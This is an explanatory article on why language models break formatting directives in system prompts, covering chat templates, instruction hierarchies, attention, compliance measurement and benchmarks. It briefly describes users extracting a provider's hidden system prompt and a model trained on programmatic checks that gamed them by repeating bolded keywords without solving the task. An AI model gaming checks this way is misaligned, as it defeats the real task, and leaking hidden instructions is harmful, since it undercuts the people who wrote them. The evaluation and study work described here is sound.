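# Why language models ignore formatting instructions placed first in a system prompt

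## How a system prompt reaches the model

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model to give it standing instructions. Some of these instructions, called formatting directives, set the form of the answer, such as replying in JSON (a notation for structured data), staying under a hundred words, or ending with a fixed line. A familiar one forbids Markdown, the notation in which asterisks around a word make it bold and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet. Developers often put such a rule first and in capitals, but some models still break it.

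For example, an online shop might have a support assistant whose chat window cannot display Markdown, so customers see the raw asterisks in its answers. The developer therefore begins the system prompt with "ALWAYS answer in plain text. NO MARKDOWN", followed by two pages on deliveries and refunds. When a customer asks how to return a parcel, the assistant replies with five bullets, each starting with a bold phrase.

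A model may ignore a formatting instruction because of the customer's wording, the model's training or the length of the conversation. The software between the developer's code and the model may also be the cause, since it sometimes moves the instruction from where the developer put it. That software is the easiest of these to inspect, at least when the model runs on the developer's own machines.

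### Messages, roles and the chat template

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The developer's program handles a list of messages, each labeled with its role (system, user or assistant). A chat template, which is a short script that comes with the model, turns this list into a sequence of tokens. It writes out the messages in order and puts special tokens between them to mark where each begins and which role it belongs to. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used library for running open models, describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens".

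*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints the template for Meta's Llama 3 models. For the support assistant, it would produce one unbroken sequence. The sequence starts with a marker for the beginning of the text, then a header, which is the word "system" between an opening and a closing marker. Next come "ALWAYS answer in plain text. NO MARKDOWN", the two pages on deliveries, and an end-of-turn marker. The customer's turn follows, with a "user" header, "How do I return a parcel?" and another end-of-turn marker. The sequence ends with an "assistant" header, and the model continues from there. According to Hugging Face, leaving out that last header can make some models continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

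Markers differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and each would perform far worse with the other's.

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a more elaborate format called harmony. In its guide to the format, OpenAI (2025) ranks five roles for cases of conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Harmony's system message holds the model's identity, the date, the level of reasoning effort and the built-in tools. What most developers would call their system prompt goes in the developer message, one rank lower. The shop's directive would therefore come second in the sequence, under the heading "# Instructions", which the format supplies and which is itself Markdown.

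Only a few marker tokens distinguish a system instruction from the rest of the sequence. The standard software does not reject answers that break the instruction or give extra weight to text between system markers. The model must learn from training examples that text after one marker outranks text after another. OpenAI's API reference describes developer messages as instructions "that the model should follow, regardless of messages sent by the user", which is the aim of this training. According to the harmony guide, a developer can influence the model by putting an output schema in the developer message, but OpenAI does not promise full adherence. Ensuring full adherence requires separate code that restricts which tokens the model can produce.

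A test by Wang and colleagues shows that a model can behave as if it respects roles on familiar data without having learned them. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system prompt set a task and the user's text, though it could pass for a request, was only material for that task. They then swapped the contents of the two roles. If the model had relied on the role markers, its answers should have changed, but they stayed largely the same. This suggests that the model had learned to recognise the kinds of task that usually appeared in the system prompt and made little use of the markers. The result does not carry over directly to commercial systems, because it comes from one small model after narrow training.

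### How a directive loses its system status

The quickest check is to print the rendered prompt, which is the sequence produced by applying the template. In Hugging Face's library, `apply_chat_template` returns it as readable text when `tokenize=False`. If that text is then tokenized, automatic special tokens should be turned off, or some will appear twice. For gpt-oss, OpenAI publishes a renderer whose tokens the developer can decode into text. The printed prompt shows whether the directive is present, which markers enclose it, and what comes before it.

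The printout should come from the software that will serve the model. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found that a registry was delivering a template for a Gemma 4 model that differed from the one stored in the model file. The delivered template still contained a system turn, so it would have kept a formatting directive, but a user could not have confirmed this by checking the original file.

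**Templates without a system role.** Google's Gemma models, up to and including Gemma 3, use only two roles, user and model. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers to put system-level instructions inside the first user message. If a program sends a system message anyway, the Gemma 3 template puts its text in the user turn. In the printout, the shop's directive then follows the marker that opens the user's turn and runs straight into the question about the parcel, as though the customer had typed both. A member of the Gemma team, replying to wnma3mz in *tokenizer chat_template has no role system*, said the team made the same choice in Gemma 2 to simplify its own pipeline, and called it "not better or worse, per se".

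In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of folding the system prompt into the user's message. They gave eight models pairs of incompatible rules, such as JSON against plain prose, with one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and recorded how often the answer followed the system prompt. They compared this with the models' choices when both rules were in the user's message. The difference shows the effect of the system role itself. For Gemma-3-27B it was +0.02, practically zero, as expected, because the template turns both arrangements into nearly the same sequence.

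Gemma 4 has a real system turn with its own marker, as Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* documents. Gemma-4-31B scored +0.45, meaning it followed an instruction more often when it came from the system prompt. The template can't be credited with all of that difference, because the two Gemma generations were also trained differently, and the smallest Gemma 4 model in the test, which also has the new markers, scored -0.03. Two Llama models scored -0.29 and -0.26, so they followed an instruction less often when it came from the system prompt. A separate role in the template makes it possible to train a model to treat system instructions differently, but some models have learned little from it or have learned the wrong thing.

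With no conflicting instruction, all eight models, including Gemma 3, obeyed more than 94% of the time. So if the customer only asked how to return a parcel and didn't mention format, losing the system role through folding probably didn't cause the bullets.

**System and developer messages.** Whether "system" and "developer" mean the same thing depends on the model and the service. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, reserved a "platform" role for OpenAI's own messages and noted that the developer role was formerly called "system" (OpenAI, 2024). In harmony, "system" again names the top rank. OpenAI's API converts between the two labels. According to an OpenAI reply in the forum thread *How is Developer Message Better than System Prompt*, the reasoning model o1 receives system messages as developer messages, while GPT-4o receives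 developer messages as system messages. Microsoft's Azure service also treats a system message to the o-series models as a developer message, and Jaya Shankar G S (2025), in *Clarification on Chat Completion Roles, Capabilities, and Exposing Chain-of-Thought for o4-mini*, advises against sending both in one request. A copy of the Gemma 4 template at LM Studio, a program for running models locally, opens a system turn if the first message has either label.

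In all these cases the shop's instruction has the highest priority available to a developer, and the choice of label hardly matters. The exception is when someone writes a custom renderer for gpt-oss and puts the instruction in harmony's system message because the name looks right. OpenAI trained the model on a different layout, and the guide recommends following that layout as closely as possible. A developer can check for this mistake by printing the prompt, where each message starts with its role name.

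A company that hosts a model can insert its own text ahead of everything the developer sends, and the developer cannot print that text. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, August 2025) describes a simple way to detect it. Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the API and got the right date back, which the model could not have known from training. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", he got the date in French, so his instruction took effect without replacing the provider's text.

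Users have extracted what they believe to be the hidden text. In the version a developer posted to OpenAI's forum under the heading *TO OPENAI*, the model should avoid heavy formatting such as Markdown, LaTeX or tables unless someone explicitly requests it, but "Bullet lists are acceptable." Willison reproduced another extract, which he could not confirm. It opens in the same way but lacks the sentences on Markdown and bullets, and is mostly about answer length. The forum version's advice against Markdown is consistent with OpenAI's prompting guide. According to a quotation from the guide in another forum thread, *FYI*, GPT-5 in the API does not use Markdown by default.

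This permission to use bullets would make the support assistant's instructions less clear. A model that followed both texts faithfully would still write no bullets, because the permission doesn't require them. But the developer's phrase "NO MARKDOWN" doesn't specify whether a plain bullet character counts as Markdown, and the sentence higher up suggests that bullets are allowed. A developer who could see that sentence would name bullets in the directive.

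The hidden text also changes over time. In a later extract, which a user attributed to GPT-5.2 in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, the default is Markdown or plain text, depending on the audience, and developers and users can override it. This fits OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which describes a small set of hard rules that apply to everyone and a larger set of defaults that can be overridden. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call the layered prompt a "prompt stack" and point out that the people who write its layers cannot fully see one another's instructions.

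Provider text could also weaken a directive by pushing it away from the start. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model, adding a few harmless general sentences above the key instruction cut success on one test from 100% to below 50%, and blank filler tokens also weakened the instruction. Providers presumably train their models with their own text in place, which should reduce the effect, but outsiders cannot check this.

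Anthropic's web interface and mobile apps for Claude use a system prompt that, among other things, encourages the model to put code snippets in Markdown. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. Someone who tries out the shop's directive in the app and then ships it through the API has tested it under a different set of instructions, and may wrongly conclude that it works or that it doesn't. Testing through the channel that customers will use avoids this problem.

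The "instructions" field in OpenAI's Responses API applies to a single call, so the program must send it again every time, as a user explains in *System and Developer Roles in messages and Instructions in Responses.Create?*. If the developer includes an instruction to use plain text in the first call only, the assistant answers the first question in plain text and the second in bullets. This looks as if the model has stopped following its instructions, but the developer's log of outgoing requests will show that the second call didn't include them.

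### What attention does with the directive

Suppose the printout is in order and the directive stands where it should. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, it can now influence the answer only through attention, the operation by which the model, at each token, takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it as

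Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The model computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these lists, with one row per token. To update a token, the model takes the key of each token up to and including that one, multiplies each entry by the matching entry in the query, and adds up the products to get a score for that key. It divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, because long keys would otherwise produce very large scores and hamper training. The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The model performs this calculation in many parallel units called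 heads (eight per layer in the original design) and repeats it in each layer.

The attention formula has no term for role or rank. A system marker is one more token with a key and a value, and it makes a difference only so far as training has shaped those numbers. The one hard constraint is that a token cannot attend to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The model therefore processes the shop's directive without any information about the customer's question. The directive can affect the answer only if later tokens, those of the question and especially those of the answer, attend to it. Because the weights sum to one, every added token competes for a share of the attention, an effect called attention dilution.

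Attention weights are a poor measure of how much each part of the prompt influences the model's output. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a baseline model directed on average 46.7% of its attention to the first token, and 83% in one layer, whatever that token was. In a template like Llama 3's, the first token only marks the beginning of the text and carries no instruction. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one even when it has nothing useful to fetch, so it puts the spare weight on the first token. That token's value is close to zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets out, so a large weight on it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

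Qiu and colleagues then added a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output towards zero. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.8% and the model's general performance improved slightly, so the model had not needed the large share to perform well. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that this evidence stops at 15 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, well short of some models now in use. Even so, heavy attention at the start of a prompt may not mean that a directive placed there has much influence on the model's output.

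The converse experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation by a fixed amount, so that these tokens received 16 to 24% more attention. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with one billion parameters, and possibly got worse in one with three billion. These small models were not trained to follow instructions, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the extra attention only over short distances. A formatting directive also consists mostly of content words, which the experiment did not boost. The result is therefore only a reason to doubt that more attention on "NO MARKDOWN" would by itself produce plain text.

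If a head's attention weight on a token is close to zero, the head takes almost nothing directly from that token at that step. The token's information may still reach the head indirectly, because an earlier layer may have copied it into a token in between.

Researchers therefore look for what has reached the model in its activations, the numbers it computes at each token and layer as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict some property, such as which instruction the answer will follow. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of their test conflicts. From the activations at the last token before the answer, the best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only which rules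 were in conflict, in which direction and in what style reached 80%. The other 17 points come from information in the activations that those labels do not capture.

So even when a model nearly always follows the user over the system prompt, the conflict is detectable in its activations before it generates any text. To test whether the model uses this information, the same researchers added a probe's direction to the activations during generation. On four of the conflicts, including JSON against plain text, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%, and also led to refusals and repetition.

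## Measuring whether a formatting directive is followed

Developers can measure how often a model follows a formatting directive by its compliance rate, the fraction of responses that satisfy the directive. This requires a test for each directive and enough responses to run the test on, but not access to the model's activations, which few developers can inspect.

### Writing a checker

A short program can check compliance with many formatting directives, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) call these directives verifiable instructions in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. For the shop's "NO MARKDOWN", the program would search each answer for pairs of asterisks, for backticks, and for lines that begin with a hyphen, an asterisk or a hash sign.

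Very few instructions are completely verifiable, as Zhou and colleagues admit. An asterisk in the shop's answers may mark a footnote about public holidays. The developer also has to decide whether a plain bullet character breaks the rule. Before relying on the program, it helps to read a few dozen answers by hand and compare them with its results.

Zhou and colleagues score every answer twice. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks seven altered versions, and passes the answer if any of the eight complies. The altered versions are made by deleting the asterisks that mark bold and italics, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. Loose scoring reduces failures caused by harmless extras. For example, if a rule requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, strict scoring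 fails it, though most readers would accept it.

Loose scoring can also hide the fault a developer cares about. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) explains that correct JSON passes loose scoring even after the words "Sure, here is the answer:". A program that expects pure JSON would fail on that first line, so testing for that case requires strict scoring. So does testing for the shop, because loose scoring would delete the bold markers before looking for them.

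### How many answers to collect

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce plain text on one run and bullets on the next. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how often the model ignores a formatting instruction.

Suppose the developer collects 50 answers and 46 pass. The compliance rate is 46/50, or 92%, but another 50 answers would probably give a slightly different figure. If the true rate is p, the rate measured over M independent answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/M, as Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *p1*. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. A 95% interval, in the version known as the Wilson interval, contains every p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors:

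|0.92 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/50)

Solving for p gives a range of about 81% to 97%. At the lower end, the standard error is about 0.055, and 1.96 times that is 0.11, the difference between 0.81 and 0.92.

With 46 passes in 50, the model might break the rule anywhere from once in 30 answers to nearly once in five. Even 50 passes in 50 are compatible with a true pass rate of 93%. With 460 passes in 500, the interval for the true pass rate narrows to between 89% and 94%.

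The answers should cover a range of customer questions. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, the noise from random generation depends on the total number of answers, so answering ten questions five times each gives about as precise a measurement as answering one question fifty times. The same researchers used a small Qwen model to write 16 system prompts and sampled 128 answers per question under each. The differences between system prompts were much larger than the noise on questions with verifiable constraints, but smaller than the noise on competition mathematics. A change to a system prompt can therefore have a visible effect on format even when its effect on other abilities is too small to detect.

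The compliance rate per answer overstates how consistently a customer sees the right format across several answers. If each answer complies with probability 0.92, independently of the others, four in a row all comply with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%. *MMMT-IF* (2024), a benchmark of conversations about images, includes a separate metric for this kind of consistency. Even the human raters who wrote its reference answers followed only 94% of the instructions on average.

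### One rule or all of them

A system prompt usually contains several rules, so evaluators can report two rates. The per-rule rate is the share of individual rules that the answers satisfy, and the all-rules rate is the share of answers that satisfy every rule. The two rates can differ widely. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions with 11.9 rules on average. OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of the rules but only 26.9% of the instructions in full.

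If answers followed each of twelve rules independently 60% of the time, only 0.2% of answers would follow all twelve. The actual figure is much higher, so the violations must cluster, presumably in the longer and harder instructions.

The developer needs the share of answers that follow "NO MARKDOWN" to find out whether that rule works. The share that follow every rule shows how many answers could go to customers unchanged. Published scores use both measures, so comparing two models makes sense only if both scores are of the same kind.

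### What the public benchmarks test

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval, which became the standard benchmark for verifiable instructions. It has 541 prompts, each combining a request with one or more rules from 25 types. The researchers removed contradictory combinations and edited the prompts by hand. Three of the 25 types require Markdown, such as an exact number of bullet points, and none forbids it. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring. Current models score close to the maximum, partly because developers have trained them on the same types of rule.

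In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' skill at following familiar rules carries over to unfamiliar ones. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts that combine real user requests with 58 new types of rule. One rule requires two statements for every question in the response. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

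Scores on IFBench have risen a lot since then, but unevenly. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, reported in May that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Three Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top in general capability. Developers can't assume that the most capable model is the best at keeping to a format. Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated, but a month later Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, dropped it from its overall index "due to saturation". The leading score has since moved by less than half a point, to 83.3%, which means the top model still fails about one prompt in six.

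Multi-IF, which He and colleagues released in 2024, extends IFEval to 4,501 multi-turn conversations in eight languages, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the format: the user makes a simple request, then asks for a new version with a format rule, then adds another change. Over three turns, the best model's score at the time fell from 87.7% to 70.7%, which *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) cites as instruction forgetting. But the number of rules also grows with each turn, so the drop alone can't show that the model forgot anything.

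IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF put the rules in the user's messages, while *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts them in the system message. It uses 500 system messages drawn from real usage logs and refined by annotators, each paired with a five-turn conversation written for it. The rules cover format, style, role, content and more. In about a fifth of the turns, the user asks for something that contradicts the system message. Besides the per-rule and all-rules rates, *SysBench* measures how many turns a conversation lasts before the first violation. GPT-4o averaged 2.7 of the five turns.

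AgentIF, Qi and colleagues' benchmark, uses the system prompts of 50 real agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools. Each of its 707 instructions combines a system prompt with a user's query, and the average length is 1,723 words. AgentIF therefore shows how well a model follows a long, realistic set of rules, but it gives little evidence of whether the model ranks those rules above the user's wishes.

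The newest benchmark of this kind is *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One part of it places up to three IFBench rules at different points in a conversation. To make sure the tasks are possible, the researchers kept only those that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Benchmark | Where the rules stand | What checks them | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
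| IFEval | User message | Program | 95.0% (Qwen3.5-27B, 2026) | LLM Stats |
| IFBench | User message | Program | 83.3% (Grok 4.3, 2026) | Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* |
| Multi-IF | User messages, over three turns | Program | 70.7% by the third turn (2024) | *Hy-MultiTurn* |
| ComplexIF, format rules | User messages, over 4–10 turns | Program | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | Xu and colleagues |
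| SysBench | System message | GPT-4o | 76.6% (GPT-4 Turbo, 2024) | Qin and colleagues |
| AgentIF | System prompt joined to a query | Program, GPT-4o or both | 27.2% (QwQ-32B, 2025) | Qi and colleagues |

IFEval is the only one of these benchmarks on which models score near the maximum. Its top score comes from a site that collects results from other sources, but Xu and colleagues also describe frontier models as scoring near the maximum. The SysBench and AgentIF scores are from since-replaced models, and today's models would probably do better.

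A high score on IFEval or IFBench does not show that a model follows its system prompt. In the standard version of these tests, the rule is in the same message as the request, and nothing contradicts it. The shop's directive is in the system prompt, two pages before the question, and a customer may contradict it by asking for a list. Such tests would miss the bias towards user instructions that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found in two Llama models. SysBench and IHEval are closer to the shop's situation, and IHEval includes conflicts between system and user instructions. For a particular product, 50 answers generated with its own system prompt are better evidence than any of these scores.

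### Unreliable judges and contrived rules

No short program can check a rule such as "sound friendly", so researchers often have a second language model judge the answers. To measure how much the choice of judge matters, Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses on the part of ComplexIF that covers matters such as tone and audience. A model's score shifted by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge. Pairs of judges agreed on 94–96% of individual verdicts, but two judges who each passed 90% of items at random would agree on 82%. After correction for chance, agreement was moderate, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a judge is more useful for comparing two models or prompts than for measuring how often a model follows instructions.

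In SysBench, the judge agreed with human evaluators more than 94% of the time, using a checklist that people had written for each turn. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But if the shop's assistant breaks its rule in 8% of answers and the judge errs in 5%, every 100 answers will contain, on average, 8 violations and 5 judging mistakes. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the top-scoring models in SysBench, and earlier research cited by Xu and colleagues found that judges may favour their own output. For "NO MARKDOWN", the developer can avoid these problems by checking the answers with a program instead.

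Checking by program has a different weakness, because any answer that satisfies the check gets credit, even a useless one. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can seem unnatural or contrived, since they chose only rules that code can verify. Few customers, for example, want every few words in French. When they trained models with these checks as the reward, compliance rose, but some answers became useless. One model, given a word problem about a flower shop's profits and rules on length, keywords and highlighting, kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

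The shop's checker would also pass an empty answer, because an empty answer contains no Markdown. The developer should also check at least a sample of answers to confirm that they explain how to return the parcel.

### Changing one thing at a time

The same measurement can help find the cause of a failure. Suppose 30 of 50 responses pass with the full prompt, which gives an interval of about 46% to 72%. The developer makes one change and runs the same questions again, with the same model version and settings. If 45 pass (79% to 96%), the change almost certainly matters. If 33 pass, the difference could easily be chance. After each test, the developer restores the original prompt, so that each test differs from it by only one change.

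1. Try the directive with a trivial request. The system prompt contains only "ALWAYS answer in plain text. NO MARKDOWN", and the user asks for the names of five fruits. If Markdown still appears, the shop's other rules and the conversation history can't be the cause. Either the directive isn't reaching the model, or its wording is unclear, or the model's formatting habit is too strong. The request must be one that produces Markdown when the directive is absent. A greeting would pass under any system prompt.

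2. Move the directive to the user's message. If compliance rises, the model may be giving system text less weight, or the software may be dropping or misplacing the system message. The directive is now also closer to the answer, so position could explain the rise too. Looking at attention instead would not settle it: Qin and colleagues relabelled system text as user text and found that the attention it received barely changed.

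3. Remove competing requests. "Give me a step-by-step list for returning a parcel" becomes "How do I return a parcel?" A rise points to an instruction conflict. How much this matters depends on the model. In SysBench, Qwen2.5-72B fully complied in 68.9% of turns when the user's request fitted the system message and in 56.5% when it didn't, while GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on both.

4. Move the directive within the system prompt, from the first line to the last, without changing its wording. A rise means that position matters. If nothing changes here but moving the directive to the user's message helped, the role is the more likely cause.

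5. Cut the history by sending the failing question as the first message of a new conversation. If that helps, either the conversation had become too long or the model was copying the format of its earlier answers. To tell these apart, the developer can restore the history and rewrite the earlier answers in plain text. Qin and colleagues did something similar by replacing earlier answers with correct ones. Compliance improved, mainly in conversations where later questions depended on earlier ones. Where the questions were independent, the change was no larger than random variation.

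6. Remove the other rules, leaving only the directive and the customer's real question. A rise suggests that another rule conflicts with the directive or that there are too many rules. Putting them back half at a time can identify a single culprit, such as "set out every return option clearly". Because deleting rules also shortens the prompt, it's worth repeating the test with neutral text of the same length in their place.

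7. Make the task easier while keeping the full system prompt. The customer might ask which carriers the shop uses instead of how to return a damaged gift from abroad. A rise suggests that the harder task interferes with the rule, provided that the easier question also produces Markdown when the directive is absent.

If none of these changes helps, the model's formatting habit is the most likely explanation. If several help a little, there is probably more than one cause, and the developer can test the changes in pairs to see whether their effects add up.

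## When the user's message asks for a different format

If the shop's assistant goes back to plain text once the customer stops asking for a list, the earlier lists were caused by an instruction conflict, in which two sources give instructions that cannot both be followed. The developer needs to know whose instruction the model should have followed before treating those answers as faults.

### Who decides the format

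OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules are OpenAI's fixed limits, mostly prohibitions meant to prevent serious harm. System instructions also come from OpenAI, but can vary with the product or the user's age. Developer instructions come from whoever calls the API, and user instructions from the person in the chat. Guidelines are defaults that developers and users can change. Quoted text, tool output and the model's own earlier answers have no authority. The model should set an instruction aside if it conflicts with a higher one, or if a later message at the same level contradicts it.

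Under this order, "NO MARKDOWN" still applies when a customer writes "Give me a table of your delivery options," so the customer should get the options in plain text. OpenAI wants developers to have "broad latitude" and expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. A format rule may also have a purpose the user cannot see, since in some products another program reads the model's output and typically needs a precise format.

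The model should discard only the parts of the user's request that conflict with the system prompt. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a math tutor to give hints and never the full solution, and a student demands a step-by-step solution. In the compliant answer, the model goes through the problem step by step but asks the student to work out each step. The shop's assistant could likewise put each delivery option on its own line, with the price and the number of days written out in words.

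OpenAI's own views on format rank much lower than the developer's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* calls the spec's formatting advice "default guidance". A user can override a guideline without mentioning it. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. If the shop's system prompt didn't mention format, a customer could therefore get a table by asking for one, and perhaps bullets just by writing in bullets.

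Other providers use a similar order. According to Neumann and colleagues, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic set baseline rules that neither developers nor users can override, and the developer's instructions rank below these. Users can often save style preferences, but these have the lowest priority. The shop's rule should therefore override a customer's saved preference for bullet points.

This order of authority seems stable. OpenAI revised its Spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and questions based on false premises.

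### When breaking the directive is correct

Some answers that fail the shop's checker are what the developer asked for, or what the order of authority requires.

The most common reason is the wording of the directive. A table sent at a customer's request complies with "Use plain text unless the customer asks for another format" but violates "ALWAYS answer in plain text. NO MARKDOWN". Many real prompts are less definite than either, with a phrase such as "Keep formatting simple", and the model has to guess what the developer would want. OpenAI asks the model to follow "the letter and spirit" of higher-ranking instructions, and the spirit is easier to infer when the developer gives a reason. If the developer adds that the chat window shows raw symbols, the model should clearly keep to plain text even when a customer asks for a table.

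A response can also break the wording of a formatting rule without defeating its purpose. If a customer asks what the two asterisks on a receipt mean, a helpful answer may well reproduce them. A checker that searches for pairs of asterisks will report a violation, even though no developer would want the model to avoid the symbols there.

A later request can also override a directive because of where the program put it. If the program puts "NO MARKDOWN" at the top of the first user message, the directive has only the user's authority, and under OpenAI's rules a later request for a table replaces it. Likewise, if the directive is in a developer message and the program later inserts another developer message requesting a comparison table, the model should follow the newer one.

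A developer measuring how often the model wrongly breaks the rule should first exclude the conversations in which breaking it was right. For a default such as "unless the customer asks", this leaves only the conversations in which the customer didn't ask.

### Open and implied conflicts

In an open conflict, the user names a format that the directive forbids, as in "give me a table". In an implied conflict, the user only hints at a format, for example by writing in Markdown, pasting a bulleted packing list, or asking for the "pros and cons" of two carriers. None of these messages requires a Markdown reply, since the assistant can discuss pros and cons in two plain paragraphs. A model that replies with bullets has therefore broken the directive without being asked to.

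A cue like this could change a guideline, but it shouldn't change a developer's instruction. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-ranking text, including its own earlier answers, affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles.

Controlled studies of conflicting instructions have mostly stated both rules explicitly, because a program can then check which one the answer follows. In all three experiments described below, the user states the opposing rule, so the results show how a model ranks explicit instructions but not how much a customer's own bullets make the model more likely to answer in bullets. A developer can measure that effect by sending each question twice, once in plain sentences and once in Markdown, and comparing the compliance rates.

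### How far compliance falls

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,538 examples in nine tasks, which cover formatting, ordinary language work such as translation, protecting a password, and using tools. The researchers ranked system messages highest, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool output, and tested 13 models.

For the formatting tasks they took prompts from IFEval and split each in two. The format rule went into the system message and the request into the user's message. They then compared three versions. In the reference version, the rule and the request are together in a single user message. In the aligned version, the rule is in the system message and the user doesn't contradict it. In the conflict version, the user's message also contains a format rule that is incompatible with the system's. These are the scores for single-turn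 formatting, in which a model gets credit only for following the system's rule:

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 82.3% | 33.9% |
| Mistral Large | 83.6% | 81.7% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.3% | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9% | 68.4% | 10.8% |

Moving the rule to the system message lowered most models' scores by only a few points, though Claude 3 Sonnet's fell by more than 12. When the user's message conflicted with the rule, every model scored at least 39 points below its reference score. GPT-4o had the highest score in this conflict test, but it followed the system's rule only about half the time. It scored above 90% at protecting a password, even when a user tried to trick it, so a model that keeps to its system instructions in one kind of task may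 not do so for format.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the failures by which rule the model followed. In 87% of the formatting failures, the model followed only the user's rule, which was the lower-ranking one. In another 10% it partly followed both rules, and in 3% it followed neither.

The timing of the user's request made a large difference. In a two-turn version, the six models in the table averaged 79.6% when nothing contradicted the system message. The average fell to 59.5% when the earlier turn contained an opposing instruction, and to 17.7% when the current message also contained one. A customer's request for a table is therefore less likely to override the system prompt if it came two questions ago than if it comes in the current message.

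Wording the system rule more strictly helped most when the opposing instruction came only in the earlier turn, where it raised average compliance from 41.0% to 55.4%. With opposing instructions in both turns, compliance rose only from 12.3% to 16.1%. In the tasks that also varied the user's wording, a stricter user instruction lowered compliance with the system message, so the models were responding to how strictly instructions were worded as well as to which message had priority.

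The researchers also tried stating the order of priority at the top of the system message, but this brought no noticeable improvement overall. Mistral Large's average on the two formatting tasks fell from 42.6% to 39.6%. An instruction in the system message is unlikely to make a model prioritize system text if it doesn't already do so.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simpler conflicts and found equally low compliance. They combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of opposite rules. The pairs were English or French, capitals or lowercase, over 300 words or under 50, at least ten sentences or fewer than five, using or avoiding certain keywords, and using one word often or rarely. They put each rule of a pair in the system message in turn, which gave 1,200 prompts.

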